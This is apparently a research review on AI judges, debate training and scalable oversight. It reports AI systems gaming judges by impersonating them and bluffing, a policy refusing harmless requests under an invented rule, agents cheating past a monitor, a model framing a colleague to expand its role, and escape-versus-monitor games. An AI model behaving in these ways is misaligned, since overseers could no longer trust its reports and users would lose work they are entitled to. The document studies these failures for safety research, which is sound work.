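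One of their examples shows how a critic can persuade a judge with a bad argument. A program used the wrong formula to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting at the centre. A weak critique found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique tried a network with two outer points, wrongly claimed that the answer was 4, and pointed out that the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

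The correct answer is 5. It takes one step to reach an outer point, one to return, and an average of three more to reach the other outer point. The critic was right to reject the program, but its counterexample contained a mistake that the judge missed.

### What only training can show

Selecting from 50 answers could make the danger look larger than it would be in training, because the selection uses the judge's real scores, as if the solver could predict them perfectly. In a discussion of the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, a reader said of similar experiments that this was unrealistic for current models. The selection could also make the danger look smaller, because it treats each question separately. A policy in training can learn from thousands of questions and may discover a style of answer that wins the judge's approval on all of them, which Arcadia's method can't detect.

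A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't reliably predict how training will turn out, as Lee and colleagues found with reward models. Arcadia Alignment points out that a policy can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge gives better answers higher scores on average.

Training can also change the critic. Elasky and colleagues asked the critic for its opinion and gave it no reward for winning. A critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution may learn to invent convincing faults in correct work. A judge that usually follows the critic would then reject correct solutions, and the policy would learn to avoid them.

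## Training against an AI judge, with and without a critic

Researchers measured how far training can exploit a reward model's errors several years before anyone showed that a critic could help.

### How far a flawed reward can take a policy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict its choices, then optimised a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern they called *overoptimisation*.

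They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance, *d*. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy's outputs have moved from those of the original policy. When the policy writes *n* replies and submits the one the proxy likes best, the gold score follows a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α reflects how much real improvement the proxy can produce, and β how quickly its errors reduce that improvement. The score peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 replies. At d = 4, the best of about 24 million, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it still fitted for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with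 the logarithm of *d* in place of the second *d*.

Larger proxies and more labels reduced the problem. A penalty for drifting from the original policy did not help much, because it had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. They also warned against extrapolating the curves to more capable models, because their own models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

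More labels are a slow remedy, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Letting K grow much beyond log M gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so it raises the achievable improvement by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Aouad and colleagues proved this for a simplified model in which the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a bell curve. The formula also closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

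Debate is meant to improve the reward without collecting more labels. The policy also acts as the critic, so a more capable policy should be a more capable critic. Kenton and colleagues therefore think debate is more likely than other remedies to keep working as models improve.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

The policy was a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Half were used for training and half for testing. The policy at first scored slightly below the judge on these problems, but soon passed it.

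One round of training works like this:

1. The solver receives a problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique. Depending on the run, the limit is 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic gets the rest.
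4. Training makes the more highly rewarded solutions and critiques more likely.

The same model plays both the solver and the critic, with different prompts. For each problem, the training procedure picks one of the two turns at random, and the model writes several versions of it. If the procedure picks the critique, the model writes one solution and then several critiques of it. Because the critiques all respond to the same solution, differences in their rewards come from the critiques themselves, apart from noise in the votes.

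In the baseline runs, the judge received the solution without a critique. In a third kind of run, a program replaced the judge and compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other runs, the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

The judge's score was the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. The MCC uses four counts: correct answers that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN), and wrong answers that it accepts (FP) or rejects (TN).

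MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose 70 of a policy's 100 answers are correct early in training. The judge accepts 63 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so its MCC is (63 × 20 − 10 × 7) / √(73 × 70 × 30 × 27), or about 0.58. Later the policy still gets 70 right but has learned to sound more convincing, and the judge now accepts 68 of the correct answers and 25 of the wrong ones. Its acceptance rate has risen from 73% to 93%, which looks like progress to anyone watching the reward, but its MCC has fallen to about 0.25.

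The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject good answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore treated a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking, whichever player caused it.

### What happened during training

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on the test problems peaked early and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver had learned to manipulate the judge instead of solving the problems. It adopted an authoritative tone, declared some problems flawed, and wrote passages as if it were the judge or the critic. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Over the same period, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became more superficial.

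With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other habits.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
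| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The 45% figure discussed earlier is calculated from these peaks. Its floor is the trained baseline, whereas weak-to-strong studies use the weak model's own score. The uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest, because the statistics treat several attempts at the same problem as independent and the ceiling comes from a single run.

Comparing peaks also favors the baseline, because a developer with no answer key couldn't tell when it had peaked at 72.6% and would probably train past that point. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability of the debate runs more important than the two extra points. This seems right, because such a developer could leave a stable method running without having to find its peak.

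The experiment also suggests why reward hacking spreads so easily. When the policy trained on correct answers, its reward was much higher on the practice problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when it trained against the judge. Learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did, perhaps because the judge has the same weakness on every problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. Hacking began sooner when the policy had only a fifth of the training data. The researchers warn that even a few exploitable problems could therefore disproportionately affect how a model behaves elsewhere.

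### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could make up for a poor judge. They turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve problems on its own. They also tried a longer debate in which the solver replied to the critique before the judge voted.

The policy soon fooled the weakened judge when there was no critic. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the policy was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal had made no difference, apparently because there was little decline left to prevent.

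The judge in the longer debates started with a lower MCC than the normal judge, but its MCC fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. If so, developers who test a judge before training, as they naturally would, are measuring the less important of the two.

The arguments were worse than these results suggest. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution, and the solver responded with emphatic, accusatory rebuttals. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in the longer debates, and the solver's first answers improved. The researchers call this a tentative reason for optimism but acknowledge that the later turns were not what they had hoped for.

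### Instructions to mislead

In another test, the solver's prompt included an instruction to give a wrong final answer. At first the solver complied, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in its solution, and accuracy was very low. But the judge still rewarded answers that looked correct, and the solver gradually learned to ignore the instruction. Its peak accuracy was about the same as a normally instructed solver's, with or without a critic. The critic again kept the judge's verdicts more reliable.

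With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict every time. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors in the solutions or the judge from believing them, which hurt the judge's MCC. The solver's accuracy still rose to roughly its usual level.

These results show that the reward influenced the solver more than an instruction in the prompt did. The solver could easily earn more reward by doing mathematics it was already capable of. A model with a harmful goal from earlier training might behave differently, particularly if it knew it was being trained. Kenton and colleagues describe their test as "relatively mild" and leave trained-in misbehaviour to future work.

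### Remedies that did not work

Several simpler remedies failed. One showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, in the hope that a correct solution would make the errors in a wrong one easier to spot. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness. Another made the solver write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply, possibly because the model focused on the format.

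Kenton and colleagues also tried a critic that did not learn, and it did no better than having no critic. A version of debate that allowed draws did no better either. These preliminary runs suggest that a critic has to adapt as the solver does. This may be why a stronger critic added little in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, where the solver did not learn either.

In a final set of runs, the researchers tested the critic's limits by training it against a fixed solver, using the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from. Either way, a critic that can recognise a correct solution may still fail to convince the judge, which limits how much a weak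 judge can gain from a strong critic.

### What debate training costs

Debate reached its peak more slowly than the baseline. Training two roles at once was unstable, so the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of each batch trained the solver, the part a developer wants to keep, while the rest trained the critic. Each solution also needs a critique that the judge must read.

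Sharing one model between the two roles saves memory, but what the model learns in one role may interfere with the other. Separate models would avoid this but would take twice the memory. The software is also more complicated, and Kenton and colleagues say that debate makes training harder in general.

The most important drawback is the need for a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which persuaded the judge whether or not they were right. The critic soon won on almost every problem, and Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that the solver's accuracy collapsed.

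They think the critic has a natural advantage because it sees the solution before it writes. It can tailor its attack to that solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. Even when limited to 150 words, the critic sometimes dominated the debate with bold type and emphatic language, though the solver's accuracy stayed stable. The limit also prevents honest critics from properly explaining subtle errors, since a judge might need 400 words to understand why a proof fails.

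The baseline needed no such tuning. Less obviously, the tuning depended on having an answer key, because the researchers used the correct answers to see that accuracy collapsed without a limit. A developer without an answer key would see the critic winning nearly every debate, but might not know whether it was fooling the judge or facing a very bad solver.

### When the judge gets worse and the solver gets better

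Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one by another team, which had more mixed results. That team trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using a Llama model with eight billion as the judge. Training with a critic made the solver more accurate than training without one, but less accurate than training on correct answers. After about 50 steps of training with longer debates, however, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. The critic even learned to approve a solution at first and then attack it in the last turn of the debate, when the solver could no longer reply.

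A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as better answers still get higher rewards. Suppose a harsh critic leaves correct solutions with two of the judge's eight votes and wrong ones with none. By majority vote, the judge rejects every solution. But a correct solution still gets a reward of 0.25 and a wrong one gets 0, so training favours correct solutions. This stops working if the critic becomes so persuasive that both get 0.

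The two experiments' results therefore differ less for the solver than for the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's policy could already solve most of its problems before training, and that the team had weakened it by limiting each turn to 768 tokens. They suspect the team did this to leave room for improvement. Their own policy had more to learn about mathematics. The other team's main comparison also came from a single run of each method, and the team was cautious about drawing conclusions from it. Its critic had no limit as tight as 150 words, which is another possible explanation for the difference.

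In both cases the critic got more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues accept this, comparing the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They say it is acceptable for the critic to lie, because only the solver's first answer matters in the end. This is reasonable as long as the lies do not keep the judge from noticing the useful objections.

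### An earlier success with a different goal

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided the first evidence that training debaters could help a judge, using a task where the judge lacked information. The questions were about short stories that only the debaters could read. Two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model defended a correct and a wrong answer, quoting from the story as support. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts.

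Training made the debaters more persuasive. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, compared with 31% for the starting model. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. When the researchers instead trained a lone consultant to persuade the judge, the consultant became more persuasive but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

This may be because having an opponent made it harder to win with tricks that worked on only one judge. In the transcripts, the trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the trained consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters' methods also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against, while the consultant's worked less well on it.

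There was little sign that the debaters won by refuting each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading arguments for both answers from consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Debates with one turn each, and so no chance to reply, were as useful as longer ones. Most of the benefit came from seeing evidence on both sides. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, the judge could already see the whole solution, so the critic had to help by finding faults in it.

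Arnesen and colleagues also measured a different outcome. Because they assigned each debater its answer, training could improve the judge's choices but not the answers themselves. A developer who wants a more capable or better-behaved policy needs evidence about the policy's outputs, and the 2026 experiments provide that evidence.

### From supervision errors to wider misalignment

Google DeepMind is also interested in debate outside mathematics. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues argue that better supervision can prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts misbehaving in unrelated ways. Their example is a coding agent that finds it can change the tests it is supposed to pass. Training rewards the agent whenever the judge misses this. If that happens often enough, the agent may learn more generally that the ends justify the means,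 and act on this outside coding. A critic that points out the changed tests keeps the agent from learning to cheat or to generalize from it. Kenton and colleagues see this as the main reason to use debate, ahead of training models directly on honesty.

The argument holds only if debate reduces the number of supervision errors and those errors cause wider misalignment. The mathematics experiment supports the first condition for one kind of task, but the evidence on the second is mixed.

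Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on its coding tasks then behaved badly elsewhere. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with openly available models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that the models usually learned to cheat but only sometimes became more widely misaligned. In the most striking case, a small model framed a fictional colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials to expand its own role. The largest model tested showed little increase in misalignment in one setting and became less misaligned in another.

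Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Shallow Beliefs*. In five runs, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating, and gave it hints about how to cheat. They also trained the model on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed. Unlike the models that could not cheat, those that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a range of evaluations, including one that offered a chance to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system.

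This is the best support here for DeepMind's argument, because removing the opportunity to cheat also removed the wider harm. But it compares a model that cheated on nearly every problem with one that never could. Debate would reduce errors without eliminating them, and these experiments don't show whether halving the errors would halve the misalignment, barely change it, or prevent it.

Jose and Stastny also found that the effects of errors depend on more than their number. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as a model that had never cheated. The instruction seems to have changed what the model learned from cheating. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such instructions in their models, so this remedy may not be reliable either.

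A third approach made things worse. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model's answers supported cheating, even when it was challenged. It then learned to cheat and became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. A model's answers about its training are therefore weak evidence of what it will learn from it.

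Researchers also disagree about how strongly bad rewards contribute to misalignment. In one online discussion of debate, a sceptic accepted that bad rewards make misalignment more likely, but doubted that the effect was overwhelming and thought the main benefit of better rewards was more useful models. A supporter of debate replied that the effect was very uncertain and could be large.

The argument also raises a problem for debate itself. In the DeepMind experiment, the solver and the critic were one model, and training rewarded that model for misleading the judge when it played the critic. If rewarding a trick in one situation can make a model dishonest in others, rewarding a dishonest critic might have the same effect. The developer discards the critic's turns before deployment, but the model keeps what it learned from writing them. The trained solver showed no obvious sign of this in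 its mathematics, but the researchers did not test its behaviour on anything else. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk but take more memory.

### What mathematics accuracy leaves out

Kenton and colleagues did not measure deception, sabotage or any other harmful act, and they list the connection to such behaviour as future work. A rare harmful act would hardly change their accuracy figure, just as it would hardly change an average preference score. Even at its peak, the debate-trained policy answered about a quarter of the test problems incorrectly.

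The judge also had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. This made its task harder, because when the critic pointed out a real flaw in the reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether the answer happened to be right. The theory of debate relies on a judge being able to check one small disputed step, but here that was often not enough to decide whether the answer was correct.

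A narrow question also limits what the critic is rewarded for reporting. Suppose the online shop's coding agent fixes the discount bug and, in the same change, sends customer records to an outside server. If the judge is asked only whether the discount now works, the agent should win. The critic gains nothing by mentioning the customer records unless doing so helps persuade the judge that the discount is still broken.

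## AI judges where there is no answer key

The mathematics experiments used an answer key to detect when a policy was fooling its judge. Essays, advice and research plans have no answer key, so researchers who study the oversight of open-ended work need another standard, usually a stronger AI judge or a group of human experts.

### A stronger judge as the standard

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons in writing before giving a score. Their "gold-standard" judge, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, gave replies to ordinary requests a score from 0 to 9, following rules about helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and doing what the user asked.

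The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller Qwen models as judges. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to copy the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold-standard score)² / 81

A judge that gave a reply 5 when the gold-standard score was 8 earned 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89.

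The researchers then trained three small language models on new requests, with one of the Qwen judges supplying the reward. At intervals, that judge and the gold-standard judge scored each model's replies to 1,000 other requests.

When the training judge did not reason, its scores for most policies rose to the maximum of 9. The gold-standard scores rose and then fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it either.

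Both scores kept rising with reasoning judges of four or eight billion parameters. The gold-standard score improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then climbed quickly. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters still led to a decline.

Developers often choose a judge by how well it agrees with a trusted standard. The table shows why that method would have failed here. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

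| Training judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Result of training policies against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| The same, with a scoring guide for each request | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning it developed itself | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | Gold-standard score kept rising |
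| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | Gold-standard score kept rising |

The judges that reasoned also required a lot of computing power. By default, each policy trained on 32 graphics processors and its judge ran on another 32, and a full run took about 120 hours.

### What the high scores concealed

Liu and colleagues read the replies and found that the writing from the policies with rising scores had not improved. One policy, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, had largely stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, invented a rule against them, and praised its own refusal. Asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it replied that it was not allowed to write essays. The gold-standard judge treated the invented rule as real and rated the refusal as correct. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's replies and found the same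 strategy in all of them.

The researchers had expected some cheating, because policies in their early trials had tried to manipulate the judge, and they had written the judge's instructions to guard against it. After finding the new strategy, they rewrote the instructions several times to target it, but the judge still did not detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where an AI judge, in this test OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares two models' replies to the same request. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 and close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much more capable o3. On a set of harder requests, it scored only 39.1%, against 86.8% for o3.

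Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared replies in pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts. It added requirements that the user had never stated but that its own reply met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's wishes and mark down the competing reply. Judged by its scores alone, the small, cheap model appeared to have caught up with o3.

A gold-standard judge is better at exposing failure than at confirming success. If its score falls while the training judge's score rises, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. If both scores rise, the policy may be improving, or it may be exploiting both judges.

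Liu and colleagues conclude that training an effective judge requires access to the stronger judge's reasoning. But the policies that fooled the gold-standard judge had all trained against judges that copied its reasoning. Those judges may have copied its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to fool one of them could also fool the gold-standard judge.

### When two judges make the same mistake

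A second judge is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose each of two judges wrongly approves a share *p* of bad replies, and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share of bad replies that both approve is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two judges each approve 100 of the same 1,000 bad replies, both approve only 10 when their mistakes are unrelated and 55 when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. When the correlation is 1, both approve the same 100, so the second judge doubles the cost of checking without catching any more bad replies.

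Training can make two judges' mistakes overlap much more. If the policy learns to exploit a weakness in the first judge that the second shares, it may produce replies that fool both nearly every time. An audit of ordinary replies before training could show that the judges have few mistakes in common and still miss this weakness.

The experiment does not show how often such weaknesses carry over. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are OpenAI models, so a judge from another developer might have done better. The policies trained from the two other starting models also did worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama one.

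Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges, varying their instructions and training them on adversarial replies. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so people know which replies to examine. Agreement is harder to interpret because the judges may share a blind spot. To find out whether they do, a developer needs examples of bad replies that both approve, and someone other than the judges has to recognise them as bad.

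### Human experts as the standard

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used human experts to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. If AI systems do more of this research, someone will have to decide which of their ideas to pursue, usually long before anyone knows which would succeed.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of three, scored the proposals individually, discussed them in pairs, and then revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for individual scoring and four for discussion.

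The experts often disagreed. According to the paper by Baig and colleagues, a researcher's initial preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their pair 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. After the discussions, the figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons.

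The final test contains only the 92 pairs where a strongly confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time, but that was after a discussion and on unusually clear cases. Most of the original comparisons had no consensus for a model to match.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. Other models scored as low as 41%. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When given examples of earlier preferences, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular expert tended to like.

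Another, more systematic bias was that the models often focused on how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have agreed with them on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. If several models have this bias, a panel of them would probably agree on the wrong proposal.

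### How much 92 pairs can show

A model that guessed on every pair would usually score within this range:

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 50% ± 10 percentage points

Fable 5's 60% is at the upper edge of the range expected from guessing. If all 19 models the researchers tested had been guessing independently, the chance that at least one would score above that range is 1 − 0.975^19, or about 38%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals and so are not fully independent.

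Some evidence suggests that the result was more than luck. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions of the test.

The other scores give little sign that general progress in AI has improved models' judgement of research proposals. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score, 41%, is also within the range expected from guessing, so it does not show that the model tended to disagree with the experts. The test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably, and halving the margin of error would take about four times as many.

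Readers of the study also objected that the comparison with people was uneven, because the experts had discussed the proposals and the models had not. One of the researchers agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict experts' opinions.

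### Letting a benchmark keep the score

Anthropic's other study from August 2026 had much better results because its AI agents could test their ideas. Chen and colleagues had the agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, revealing private information and seeking power. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model whose TASTE score was within the range expected from guessing.

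Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. Like the agents in the weak-to-strong study, it got a score back and tried again. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents could not score well by neglecting one benchmark.

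On each of the ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. These results depended on optimising for several benchmarks, because methods optimised for just one did not generalise.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced people for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance, while the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

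Those attempts help explain how a model that is poor at judging proposals could still find good methods. The agents did not need to know in advance which idea would work, because they could test one in half an hour and get a score showing how well it did. When the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea, the agents did about as well as when they chose their own direction. Good judgement about proposals matters much more when a project takes months and its success is hard to measure.

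A benchmark also gives the agents less opportunity to persuade anyone. They submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, so a convincing description of a bad method could not raise its score. Some of the benchmarks, however, still used an AI judge to grade written answers. The researchers also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult conversations and another grades the worst behaviour in them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs.

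The researchers used Petri again when they had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, which is impressive if the score is right. But AI models produced the score, so this result is more vulnerable to shared blind spots than one based on fixed rules.

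### What the benchmarks missed

Agents can only improve a score that someone has designed. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points out that people still have to decide which measures are worth maximising, and that some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed minor in weaker models. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. The benchmarks that do exist had only about 200 examples on average, so they would probably miss rare failures, as the preference tests would.

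The tests for side effects were also coarse. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow precise instructions. Because the tests had so few questions, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported models, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail, but a fall in all ten is hard to attribute to chance. Damage to abilities the researchers did not measure could have been larger.

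Some cheating also got past the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' code before each method could be scored and reviewed records of their work afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents had imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported result. However, the agents and their monitor were the same model, so any trick that Claude Opus 4.8 is bad at recognising would be missing from the 2.4%.

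## How oversight weakens as the overseen model pulls ahead

Claude Opus 4.8 was monitoring agents exactly as capable as itself. Developers will often have to rely on a monitor weaker than the model it oversees, and they need to know how quickly its success falls as the gap grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by having language models play games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini", from getting something past it. They ran the same games with models of many different abilities, so they could plot a curve instead of reporting a result for one pair.

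### A rating for each role

Each model played both roles and received a separate rating for each. If G is the overseer's rating and H is its opponent's, the ratings work as they do in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the model it oversees wins half of its games. It wins about 24% when it is 200 points behind, 1 / (1 + 10) or about 9% at 400 points behind, and about 1% at 800.

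The researchers also measured each model's general ability, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. The 14 models' ratings ranged from 1,103, for a small Llama model, to 1,377, for a version of ChatGPT-4o.

### From general ability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues expected a model's skill at a game to change with its general ability in three stages. Below some threshold, a model cannot play at all, as a toddler cannot play chess. Above it, skill rises roughly linearly with general ability. Eventually skill levels off because there is nothing left to learn. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are.

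Suppose a model's skill in some role is 900 until its general rating reaches 1,100, rises by 1.5 points for each point of general rating from there to 1,300, and then stays flat. A model with a general rating of 1,000 has a skill of 900, one at 1,200 has a skill of 1,050, and models at 1,300 and 1,500 both have a skill of 1,200.

The researchers tested this idea on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. The ratings followed the expected curve, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy, although some weaker models did not fit it well.

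### Four games of oversight

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly their enemy. Models played both roles better as their general ability increased, and they improved faster as villagers.

In debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and a judge chose between them. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not, which is unsurprising when they argue against each other. This pattern appeared in three sets of questions, but in a fourth neither role improved much. Each set had only 20 questions.

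In code auditing, the overseen model hid a fault in a working program, and the overseer had to say whether the program contained one. The overseen model's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the overseer's barely rose.

In the last game, models acted out a story about an AI company. One played an AI trying to escape, another played its monitor, and a third narrated and decided after five rounds whether the AI had escaped. More capable models did better as the monitor but not as the AI trying to escape.

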